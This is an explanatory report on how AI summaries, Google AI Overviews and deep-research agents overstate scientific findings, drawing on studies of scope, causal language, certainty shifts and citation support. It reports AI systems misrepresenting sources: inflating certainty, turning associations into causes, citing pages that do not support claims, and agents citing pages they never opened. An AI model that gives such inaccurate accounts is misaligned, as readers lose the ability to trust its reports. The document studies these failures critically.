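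Some hints about later models come from Peters and colleagues, who asked people and chatbots how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Only 6% of the people chose a bare generic such as "XYZ is an effective treatment", and most preferred "This study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and its explanations described the wording as confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1's choices mostly matched the humans'. These are stated preferences rather than actual summaries, but ChatGPT-5's preference is consistent with what its predecessors wrote.

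The closest test of late-2026 models comes from outside medicine. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers on language models and asked OpenAI and Anthropic models whether anyone had already studied them. The models had to describe related papers, and often claimed the papers covered more than they did. One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6-Sol answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings with much more of each user's history.

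Zyskind graded how much of the question each cited paper answered. When the models described a paper as a near match, meaning it differed from the question in at most one core part, they were wrong in 34 of 43 cases. When they checked the same papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. The errors therefore came mostly from how the models wrote their answers, since they could usually spot the errors when checking was their only task.

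This is a related problem rather than a replication, because the models were answering a question about novelty, not summarising a paper. A user's question may lead a model to stretch a source to fit the question. The model had also already rated the overlap as high for all 43 claims, so most mistakes among them were bound to be overstatements. The result shows that current models can still inflate the scope of a paper, but it doesn't show how often they would do so in an ordinary summary.

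Copying more of the source's wording wouldn't necessarily keep a summary from broadening a finding. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, had five open-weight models write 178,105 very short summaries of biomedical abstracts. Between 33% and 40% of the words in the models' summaries were absent from the abstract, compared with 46% for summaries by researchers, so the models stayed closer to the source's wording. But Lyu and Ke didn't measure scope, and a summary can broaden a finding by changing "was" to "is" and leaving out "within 90 days" while reusing nearly every other word.

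### From association to cause

Peters and Chin-Yee's coding scheme has no category for causal claims. When ChatGPT-4o changed "was associated with" to "significantly lowers" in the study of women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, they coded it as a change of tense, although the switch to a causal verb is more serious.

The history of hormone therapy shows why the difference between association and cause matters. Analyses of the Nurses' Health Study, which observed women without assigning them treatments, linked taking oestrogen after menopause to a lower risk of heart disease. Randomised trials later showed the opposite, with benefits limited to younger women. Silicon Canals recounts this case in its report on an August 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Calvin Isch, Duncan Watts and colleagues. That study is the best evidence so far on whether AI summaries present associations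 as causes.

Isch and colleagues looked at social science papers that used data from a single point in time, with no randomisation and no way to tell which event came first. Such papers can rarely establish a cause, but 46% of the 194,631 they classified used causal language in the title or abstract. Medical authors do something similar. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025), which treats phrases such as "lead to" and "effective in" as causal and "associated with" as correlational, found causal claims in 31% of 81,132 conclusions. A faithful summary of a paper that makes an unsupported causal claim would repeat that claim.

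Isch and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 several versions of the same 28 abstracts to see what the model would add. It made causal claims in 99.3% of its summaries of the originals, which already had causal wording. When the researchers rewrote the abstracts to describe only associations, 89.8% of the summaries still made causal claims. This is clearer evidence of distortion than a change of tense, because the rewritten abstracts made no causal claims.

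Adding an explicit warning reduced causal summaries much more than removing the causal words did. When the original abstract included a short note that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish causality on its own, the share of causal summaries fell to 41.7%. Perhaps models are more likely to keep a full sentence about the study's limits than a subtle cue like "associated with", because the sentence gives them content to summarise.

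A follow-up study had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each summarise 100 articles under four sets of instructions. The later models are much newer than any that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. When the researchers asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, or for the real-world significance of the work, every model's summaries contained unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. This is a problem for the access view, since readers who can't follow a paper would ask for a plain-language summary. When the researchers asked for caution, the rate of unhedged causal claims averaged 5% across the models, although GPT-4.1 did not improve.

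According to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), summaries "can amplify" causal overstatement. The cautious "can" is appropriate because software classified the sentences, and the percentages would be too high if it labeled too many as causal. The 89.8% figure also comes from one model and a small set of abstracts. According to the researchers' lab page, University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, models may also describe the same paper differently depending on the user's attitudes, which a test with fixed instructions would not detect.

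Other evidence on causation is more limited. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether the medical literature supported 17 causal hypotheses, such as "diabetes causes renal disease". Clinicians had judged six of them unsupported, and each model correctly rejected between one and three of those. But each model was instructed to imagine that it was a researcher trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis, which encourages it to answer yes.

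*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* describes a more encouraging result from an AI agent that analysed clinical data and wrote up the results. The agent handled causal language well in most of its 17 summaries, and in the best ones it stated explicitly that the analysis could not show cause. In one, it implied causation by calling a drug difference an "independent treatment-level effect". The agent worked from the data and the analysis rather than from someone else's abstract, so it had access to the study's design.

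## Do AI summaries make findings sound more certain?

In tests so far, most language models have made findings sound more certain more often than less certain. Many of the changes were slight, though, and two of the five models in the main study added doubt to scientific findings about as often as they removed it.

That study is the June 2026 paper by Belem and colleagues, who asked models to rewrite single sentences and then whole documents. A single sentence has only one claim to follow, so a change in certainty is harder to confuse with a change in content than it is when comparing a summary with a full abstract.

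### Measuring a change in certainty

Let *c*(*x*) stand for how certain a text *x* sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. The certainty difference of a rewrite is

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the source, and a negative δ means less certain. *Certainty distortion* is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. Belem and colleagues also report the upward and downward shifts separately. If a model made 40 out of 100 sentences sound more certain and 20 sound less certain, its certainty distortion would be 60%, with two increases for every decrease.

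Because *c* can't be measured directly from a sentence, the researchers estimated the difference between the two versions by asking another LLM, gpt-5.4-mini, which one stated its main finding more confidently. They didn't tell it which version was the original. It could answer that one version was "clearly" or "slightly" more confident, or that there was no clear difference. The model agreed with the average human rating better than a typical human rater did.

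In one source sentence, the happiness of having a child "may be strongest" the first time. Gemini changed this to "is strongest" in its paraphrase, which counts as distortion whether or not the stronger claim is true. Making a claim less certain also counts, as when a model replaced "is therefore shown to be more effective" with "The results suggest".

### What happened after one rewrite

Each model paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings from fields such as biology, psychology and computer science, and also rewrote each one as a *New York Times* journalist might. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and simplified them for patients. The researchers chose half of these sentences for their uncertain wording and half for their confident wording.

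The table shows how often each model raised or lowered the certainty of a sentence, and the ratio of increases to decreases.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
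| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

These rates are high for such a simple task, but they include every shift, however small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the shifts that the judge classified as clear, the rates for news-style rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. For Claude and Gemini, at most about a fifth of the shifts in news-style rewrites were clear. Four of the five models still made 1.4 to 1.8 times as many clear increases as clear decreases.

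Few readers would notice if "We show" became "Our findings demonstrate", but other changes would matter a good deal to them. One paper concluded that 12 weeks of vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat and blood lipids in certain elderly women with diabetes. Claude's paraphrase said that the programme "significantly reduced" the fat. Another source sentence said that the water-repelling properties of a cell channel's pore were "correlated with" its activation. Gemini's news version said that altering those properties "directly dictates" how the channel opens and closes. That makes the finding sound more certain and also turns an association into a cause, so the two kinds of distortion can't always be separated.

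The news-style prompt was for one sentence suitable for publication and included no instruction to preserve the meaning. Someone who gives that prompt might expect a little journalistic emphasis, so the paraphrase figures are better evidence of unrequested changes.

Even the paraphrasing test pushed the models towards changing the hedges, because the prompt for scientific findings told them to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model that follows this rule has to replace "appears to be", and the alternatives rarely mean exactly the same thing. The prompt for paraphrasing single radiology sentences had no such rule, and the one for simplifying them told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. Part of the gap between science and radiology may therefore come from the instructions rather than the subject. The choice of sentences tends to narrow that gap,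 since the radiology set had about three times as many hedges per 100 words, so the models had more to lose.

### Why there were more increases than decreases

A summary can't make a heavily hedged sentence much less certain or a flat assertion much more certain. These limits are called *floor* and *ceiling effects*. If most of the source sentences had been hedged, even a model that changed their wording at random would have increased certainty more often than it decreased it.

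Belem and colleagues tested whether floor and ceiling effects could explain the changes in certainty by comparing the least certain quarter of source sentences with the most certain quarter. The two groups are the same size, so if these effects were the only cause, increases in the first group should be about as common as decreases in the second. In science, every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, while the models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain. In radiology, the corresponding figures were 25% to 30% and less than 16%. Llama 3.3 was the exception in both sets, lowering the certainty of the most certain sentences at least as often as it raised that of the least certain.

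This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it assumes that the confident and hedged sentences are about equally far from the middle, and they do not appear to be. The ranking gives each sentence a numerical strength based on how often it wins comparisons with others. In the science examples the paper lists, a typical top sentence has about 25 times the strength of a middling one, which has about 90 times the strength of a typical hedged one. The imbalance is far greater in radiology. A model that rewrote everything in a middling tone would therefore strengthen the hedged sentences a lot and weaken the confident ones much less, perhaps too little for the judge to detect.

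So some of the asymmetry could reflect a pull towards ordinary, moderately confident wording rather than a preference for confidence. Either way, readers no longer see the original doubt. But that pull can't explain why Claude and Gemini also made about 20% of the already confident science sentences sound more certain. For example, Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves".

Models may also make findings sound more certain because they cut hedges to shorten sentences. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But when the researchers looked only at rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of the news-style sentences. Shortening is therefore only part of the problem, though it may be a larger part in real summaries, which cut far more than these rewrites did.

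### The two exceptions

gpt-5.4-nano changed the certainty of scientific sentences less often than any other model, and slightly more often downwards than upwards. It tended to keep the source's own verbs and openings such as "We find". In radiology, though, it had the strongest upward tilt of the five, with three increases for every decrease. Its balance in science was evidently not a general habit of caution.

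Llama 3.3 shows more clearly that a model's errors can balance out without its summaries being faithful. Its increases and decreases in certainty cancelled out almost exactly in science, yet it altered the certainty of about two in every three sentences. An opposite error in another summary doesn't help someone who reads only one. Llama 3.3 also broadened findings more often than any other model in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, so a model can have a strong tendency to widen scope without a matching tendency to inflate certainty.

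In radiology, Llama 3.3 was the only model to lower certainty more often than it raised it, but this result depends on the judge. Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with an older type of classifier that scores each sentence separately. With that classifier, Llama 3.3 raised certainty in 11.8% of radiology paraphrases and lowered it in only 1.2%. The classifier matched human ratings less well than the main judge did, so the original result is better supported. Still, it would be unwise to choose Llama 3.3 for medical summaries for its caution. The classifier also found fewer changes overall than the main judge did, but it still found them in 25% to 36% of the scientific paraphrases.

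All five are small or older models by the standards of late 2026, though larger versions of three of them also changed certainty often.

### Whole abstracts

Because few people ask a chatbot to paraphrase a single sentence, Belem and colleagues ran a second set of tests on 500 abstracts from five fields, including psychology and earth sciences. They chose papers from 2020 because humans had almost certainly written the abstracts. The models rephrased each abstract in full and, separately, summarised its main findings in one sentence.

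To compare whole documents, the judge first had to find the claims that appeared in both versions, then compare how certain each one sounded. Between 15.0% and 24.8% of these shared claims changed in certainty. There were 3.1 to 11.3 increases for every decrease, a much larger imbalance than with single sentences. The two models that were exceptions in the single-sentence comparison now fit the pattern, with 3.1 increases per decrease for gpt-5.4-nano and 3.6 for Llama 3.3.

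The rates are per claim, and an abstract usually makes several claims, so altered abstracts can be common even though the rates look lower than those for single sentences. If an abstract made five claims and each had an independent 20% chance of changing, about two-thirds of the rewrites would contain at least one change.

In the findings sections of 800 radiology reports, only 2.0% to 5.0% of sentences changed. Increases in certainty were more than twice as common as decreases for three of the five models, while Llama 3.3 again had about as many of each.

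The whole-document results would be the most relevant to ordinary summaries, but they are less well supported than the sentence results. The researchers compared the judge with 129 human raters on single sentences, but had no comparable human check for whole documents. They tested the radiology version of the judge on 160 pairs of sentences designed to keep, raise or lower certainty, and used the same pairs to improve its instructions. They ran no such test on the version for abstracts. They describe the results as initial evidence, which seems right.

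The method also has two limitations. First, the published rates combine full rephrasings with one-sentence summaries and give every shared claim equal weight. Full rephrasings keep more claims, so the figures probably reflect rephrasing more than summarising. Second, the judge compares only claims that appear in both texts. If a model keeps the main result but drops a separate sentence saying that the result needs confirmation, the judge may record no change even though the reader no longer sees the warning.

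### How much certainty was already in the source?

All of these tests compare a rewrite with the text the model received, so they can't show whether much of the overstatement was there before the AI summary, as the access view argues.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* looks for this kind of overstatement within papers. The study used GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, to rate articles from eight journals on how strongly each claimed its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 10. The discussion had the lowest average rating in six of the journals, which covered subjects such as agronomy, electronics and healthcare. The humanities and social science journals showed no clear difference between sections.

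It makes sense that authors would hedge most in the discussion, where they have room to consider other explanations. But the model was given the whole article when it rated each section, so the study doesn't show what a model would conclude from an abstract alone, or whether its summary would repeat the abstract's extra confidence. The study also excluded more than half of the sampled articles, mostly because they lacked one of the three sections or a usable score, and only 16% of the humanities articles remained. No human checked the ratings. The stated reason is that the model's reading is what reaches the user, which is fair, but it leaves open whether the abstracts were actually more confident or this model only rated them that way.

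Abstracts may also be getting more confident over time. *SciZoom* counted ten hedging words in the abstracts of 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their rate fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. At the average abstract length of 177 words, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The rate fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, the two conferences with papers from before and after the release, so a change in the mix of conferences does not explain the decline.

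The rate of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" stayed almost the same. *SciZoom* treats this as a hint that LLMs were removing expressions of doubt, because a change in research norms should have made assertive words more common too. This isn't very convincing, because researchers could hedge less without using assertive words more often.

A before-and-after comparison also can't show whether a change is new or continues an older trend. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* cites a count of 2,652 articles showing that hedging in the journal *Science* had already declined between 1997 and 2021. Machine-learning research has also changed in subject matter as well as style. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared language-processing papers from before and after ChatGPT and found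 both kinds of change mixed together. They could link some of the new vocabulary to LLMs only by having GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 older passages and checking which words it introduced. They did not count hedges, but applying their method to hedging would make *SciZoom*'s result much easier to interpret.

Two later studies do account for earlier trends. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) examined the abstracts of about 639,000 preprints, which are papers posted before formal publication. After November 2022, the trend in hedging turned downwards in artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology. In medicine it turned upwards, as did the trend in words that express certainty, so medical authors seem to have been using more of both. The loss of hedges in machine learning therefore isn't common to all recent science, and it is absent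 from medicine, where false confidence could do the most direct harm.

Changes in engineering writing look more like those in machine learning. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, collected 1.8 million articles and projected the trends of 2015 to 2022 forwards. Words that soften a claim were 13.0% rarer in abstracts than projected, and words that strengthen one, such as "clearly", were 20.1% more common. This also weakens *SciZoom*'s argument about assertive words, because confident wording increased while typical LLM vocabulary was spreading. Neither study can show that LLMs caused the changes, because there is no comparable body of writing that the tools left untouched. Both also count words from a list, which can miscount words with more than one meaning, such as "may", which can express permission as well as doubt.

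Cokyasar also checked the full text of 12,866 articles. Softening words were about as common in the bodies of articles after ChatGPT's release as before it, and the 2.1% increase could easily be chance. This figure isn't exactly comparable with the one for abstracts, because it uses the earlier average as its baseline rather than a projected trend. But if the difference between abstracts and bodies is real, engineers have kept their doubts in the article and removed some of them from the abstract, which is often the only part an AI system can read without a subscription.

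## Do the cited sources support what AI answers say?

Cited sources often don't support what AI answers say, though the rate depends heavily on the questions and on what researchers count as support. Most tests of whether AI summaries preserve a finding's scope and certainty gave a model one text to rewrite. An AI search answer draws on many pages and links its statements to them. In principle, readers can follow the links to check the statements, but this only works if the linked pages support them.

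### Health questions on Google

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google over three days in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI systems. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. Overviews with citations linked to 8.5 pages on average.

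The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement and compared it with the pages it linked to. They used HallOumi, a model built to check AI text against source documents, to check each factual sentence, and counted a statement as supported if at least half of those sentences were. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of cited statements. It was stricter than the human coders who checked a sample of its results, so the researchers corrected the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%).

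In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited for this instruction contained it.

Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Excluding headings, conversational text and statements whose cited pages were unreadable, only about 40% of the factual statements linked to a page that supported them. Pages cited elsewhere in the same Overview may have supported some of the rest, but the researchers deliberately did not check this.

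Overviews cited no sources in 17.6% of answers to questions the researchers classed as high-risk, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. Question length probably explains part of this difference, because HealthBench questions can run to several paragraphs and Overviews without citations tended to follow longer questions. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the figures were 7.5% for high-risk questions and 4.3% for low-risk ones.

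Most of the cited pages were not obscure. US National Institutes of Health sites were the most common source, with 12.5% of citations. Compared with the top five ordinary search results, the Overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline somewhat more and the Cleveland Clinic less, but the differences in measured quality were small. Even a page from a respected institute may not support the sentence that cites it.

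### Right answers with the wrong sources

Doctors had written a marking scheme for each HealthBench question. One scheme gives seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 apply these schemes to the Overviews, which earned 38.2% of the available points.

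That is a poor result, but it doesn't mean that 62% of the Overviews' content was wrong, because many of the lost points were for missing content. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and only 21.6% of those for completeness. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content rather than errors. The doctors wrote their marking schemes with slightly longer chatbot answers in mind, and the Overviews averaged 283 words.

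The errors could still be serious. In 2,065 cases the doctors had named an inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews made at least one such claim. One example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

Overviews with a larger share of supported statements did not score higher for accuracy and completeness. The correlation between that share and the combined score was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%.

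Agnoli and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The web pages may be out of date or at odds with medical consensus, so following them closely doesn't help. Gemini, the Google model that writes the Overviews, may rely more on its training than on the pages it retrieves. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that seem to match. Researchers would have to compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval to tell these explanations apart.

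If the second or third explanation is right, the links don't show where the answer came from, so even a correct answer can cite the wrong source. A reader who follows a link to find out which patients or doses a claim applies to may not find the claim there at all.

The correlation needs to be read with some care. Each Overview had only about four checkable statements, so one misjudged statement could move its grounding score by 25 points, and noise like this hides real relationships. The marking schemes also mostly penalised omissions, and an omitted warning can't count as an unsupported statement. The researchers didn't test whether individual unsupported statements were true. For the shorter questions, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.06. The result is good evidence that citations are a bad guide to the quality of a whole answer, but weaker evidence that an unsupported sentence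 is as likely to be true as a supported one.

Oumi, the company that developed HallOumi, has more direct evidence that correct answers can cite sources that don't fully support them. It analysed Overviews on general questions and found that about nine in ten were accurate. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reported that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers when Google used Gemini 2, and 56% when it used Gemini 3, even though accuracy had improved. The Gemini 3 figures imply that about half of all the Overviews were correct but not fully supported by their links.

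According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that Oumi had used an OpenAI benchmark that contains errors. That is a reasonable objection to the accuracy figure, but a weaker one to the grounding figure, because checking whether a page supports an answer doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Wrong answers can also be poorly grounded in their sources. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) describes an Overview that gave the wrong opening date for the Bob Marley Museum in Jamaica, which opened on 11 May 1986. The Overview linked to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter with photos of a visit but no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. Readers who followed all three links would still not have known the correct date.

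### Why another audit found only 11%

Overviews did much better in a study reported on the psychology news site PsyPost, where about one claim in nine lacked support (Petrova, 2026, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*). For the original paper, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Google showed Overviews for 7,583 of these, and the researchers extracted 98,020 claims from them.

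The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, did not mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. One Overview, for example, described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

The two audits differed in nearly every choice that affects the result:

| | Health questions | Trending searches |
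|---|---|---|
| Topics | All health | More than half of Overviews on sport or entertainment |
| One claim is | A paragraph or bullet point | A single fact |
| Pages checked | Only those linked from that statement | Every readable page the Overview cited |
| Advice to the reader | Included | Left out |
| Partial support | Enough if half the sentences pass | Enough if the page is vaguer than the claim |
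| Share without support | About 43% | 11.0% |

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the trending searches were much simpler and note that the other team used a different grading model. Simpler questions probably do help, since many trending searches ask for something like the date of a sports event. But in Agnoli and colleagues' data, the uncorrected support rate fell only from 52.2% for questions with the shortest marking schemes to 46.3% for those with the longest, so complexity probably doesn't explain most of a gap of more than 30 percentage points.

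Medical subject matter doesn't seem to be the explanation either. The other study included 74 Overviews on health topics, though Agnoli and colleagues describe it as non-medical. Cited sources supported 94.8% of the claims in those Overviews, the highest rate of any category.

The rules for what to check probably matter more. Suppose an Overview about dulaglutide links to a press release beside a sentence on blood sugar, and to the journal abstract beside a sentence on side effects. If only the abstract contains the blood sugar figure, the first sentence fails the health audit, which checks only the link beside each claim, but passes the other one, which accepts support from any cited page. Only the stricter rule shows whether readers can find support for a claim by following the link beside it.

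Xu and colleagues instructed the model that extracted claims to skip advice, speculation and generic statements, because these are hard to verify. Skipping advice excludes much of what people want from a health answer. The instruction to keep the injured child awake, for example, would not have been fact-checked. A sentence like "exercise lowers blood pressure" might not have been either, although summaries are most likely to overgeneralize a finding in broad statements of that kind.

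They also treat vague support generously for this subject. In one case, an Overview stated when the 2026 Oscars ceremony was due to end. They counted the claim as supported because one cited page gave an end time for the 2025 ceremony and another gave the usual length. That is harmless for an awards show, but by the same reasoning, a claim about teenagers might pass because a cited page describes a trial in adults.

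Other choices made the 11% figure too high. The researchers did not read social media pages, so a claim could fail because its support was in a Facebook post. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also changed between when Google wrote the Overview and when the researchers collected the page.

Averaging the two rates, or treating one as a correction of the other, would therefore be a mistake. The health audit more closely matches the situation of a reader who clicks the link beside a medical claim. Neither audit looked specifically at how Overviews report research findings.

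### When many sources become one conclusion

*Deep research* agents run many searches and write reports of several thousand words with dozens of citations. According to *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, Pranav Narayanan Venkit of Salesforce and his colleagues tested AI search tools and research agents on 303 queries. Between about a quarter and nearly half of the search tools' claims lacked support from the cited sources, as did 97.5% of the claims in the long reports from one deep research configuration.

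A report's conclusions can still be wrong even if every citation holds up, because a conclusion depends on how the sources fit together. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) developed SmoothScore to measure one way this happens, which is claim smoothing. They count a claim as smoothed if it is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and the whole claim is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

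Their main example comes from a report on AI models that handle both pictures and text. One approach turns images into tokens, so that a model can predict them in the same way as words. A rival approach uses diffusion, in which a model starts with visual noise and gradually turns it into a picture. The question was which looked more promising. A report by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna favoured image tokens. SmoothScore processed that conclusion in five steps, with an LLM doing the work at each one:

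1. **Extract the claims.** The model picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps any hedges and limits. Here it extracted the claim that image tokens appear "more promising" than a design centred on Stable Diffusion, a well-known diffusion model.
2. **Collect the evidence.** Two separate searches cover every document the report cites, one for support and one for anything that contradicts or limits the claim. The first found that a token-based model, Emu3, had beaten the diffusion model SDXL when people judged the images. The second found a table in the same paper in which Emu3 scored lower than SDXL on an automated test.
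3. **Identify the aspects.** The model lists the topics in the documents that bear on the claim and merges duplicates. One aspect here was how well each approach performs, and another was how easily it fits with the way developers already train language models.
4. **Sort the evidence.** Each finding goes under the aspect it concerns, whichever side it favours. The two Emu3 results therefore end up next to each other.
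5. **Score the claim.** A grading model decides how much the claim would have to change to be faithful to all of this evidence, and gives it a score from 1 to 5.

A score of 1 means the claim can stand, and 2 means it needs an extra caveat. A score of 3 means something important in the claim itself has to change, such as its scope or how confident it sounds. A score of 4 means the conclusion has to become much narrower or openly mixed, and 5 means it has to be replaced. The claim about image tokens scored 4. The evidence showed that the approach was viable and improving quickly, but several of the cited studies found that diffusion models or hybrids scaled better or used less computing power.

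The score depends on how strongly a claim is worded and isn't just a count of findings for and against it. In another example, the method found 61 pieces of evidence for a claim about training reasoning models and 77 that contradicted or limited it. The claim still scored only 2, because it predicted only that a certain kind of training would become "a mainstream component", not that it would replace everything else.

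### How common smoothing was

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets. The questions were chosen because a good answer would have to combine many sources. More than half came from ResearcherBench, a set of questions about current AI research. The table gives each system's lowest and highest results across the four datasets.

| System | Claims scored 3 or more | Cited pages opened |
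|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 9–19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 0.2–2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 1.1–3.5% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 29–74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 0–0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | Not recorded |

Sol and Luna did best, but about a quarter of their main conclusions needed a material change. Nearly all of Gemini Deep Research's did, and between 22% and 35% of its claims scored 4 or more. QUEST and DR Tulu are open research systems whose models anyone can run. A human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the grading model had scored that high, so small differences between systems mean little, but the gap between Gemini and the others is large.

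Gemini also wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, about 39 per report on ResearcherBench compared with about nine for Luna. But within each system, reports that cited more documents were hardly any more smoothed than those that cited fewer, even though there was more to reconcile. The difference in smoothing between systems probably comes from something else about how they write.

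The wording of the question also mattered. Agents smoothed more when asked which of two approaches was better, perhaps because the question implies that one is. They also smoothed more when asked for an overview of a topic, where one finding can easily be taken to represent the whole field.

These questions were mostly technical, so the percentages may not apply to medicine or psychology, but the errors look familiar. Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns that recurred across systems.

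*Scope expansion* is overgeneralisation in a longer document. In an example that scored 4, one report claimed that a family of image-recognition models needs "substantially fewer parameters" and is less prone to overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to cope with new ones. Some of these models did match others with less computation in particular comparisons. But they often have as many parameters as their rivals or more, and they can overfit badly when there is little training data.

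*Premature closure* means describing an open question as if it were settled. One example concerned a technique that could let hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. The report claimed that the technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the hospitals' data while "strictly preserving" privacy, a claim that scored 5. In the cited papers, the technique reduced both problems, but performance still fell as the data became more varied, and some privacy attacks remained possible.

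In *unsupported composition*, an AI answer combines findings that nobody has tested together. A report on making large models faster recommended three methods: discarding redundant tokens, using only part of the model for each input, and stopping the calculation early when it has done enough. It concluded that using all three "ensures" that huge models can run without a big increase in delay. Each method had reduced the amount of computation in some setting, but none of the cited evidence covered the combination.

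### Why checking each claim is not enough

Unsupported composition is the clearest example of true statements adding up to an unsupported one. Suppose each of the three methods reduced costs by 30% in its own test. If the savings were independent, the combination would reduce costs by 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%. If all three removed the same wasted work, the combination would save only 30%, or less if running them together added overhead. A reader can't tell from the separate papers which of these is true. A fact-checker who looked up each method would find a supporting paper every time and might approve the whole paragraph.

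The same thing can happen in medicine. One trial might show that a drug lowers blood sugar, and another that an exercise programme does. An AI summary could fairly say that both lower blood sugar. But if it said that patients should combine them for the best control, citing both papers wouldn't be enough, because that claim would need a trial of the combination.

Selective citation is also a large part of the problem. Most fact-checking methods check whether at least one source supports a claim, and a long list of sources makes that test easy to pass. If each cited document had an independent 10% chance of containing a passage that seemed to support a claim, the chance of finding at least one such passage in *n* documents would be 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 61% with nine documents and 98% with 39. Real documents on one topic are not independent, but a claim can still have a supporting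 citation even if most of the cited evidence contradicts it.

In the audit of trending searches, only 1.4% of claims were labeled as ones on which the cited pages disagreed. The label covered direct conflicts, such as two different release years for the same film. Research papers rarely conflict so plainly. One may report that a treatment worked in adults with severe disease, and another that it made little difference in mild disease. Both results can be true, and a claim that "the treatment works" has one source that supports it and none that directly contradicts it. SmoothScore is designed for such cases, because its second search looks for limits as well as contradictions.

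It still tests only faithfulness, because the grading model has to treat the cited documents as the only evidence. A report that relied on a few one-sided papers could therefore score well by summarising them accurately.

### Pages the agents did not open

One likely reason for smoothing is that the agents had hardly read their sources. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. Sonnet 5 fetched only 2% of its cited pages in full. A snippet may well contain a paper's headline result, but it has little room to mention excluded patients or a failed experiment.

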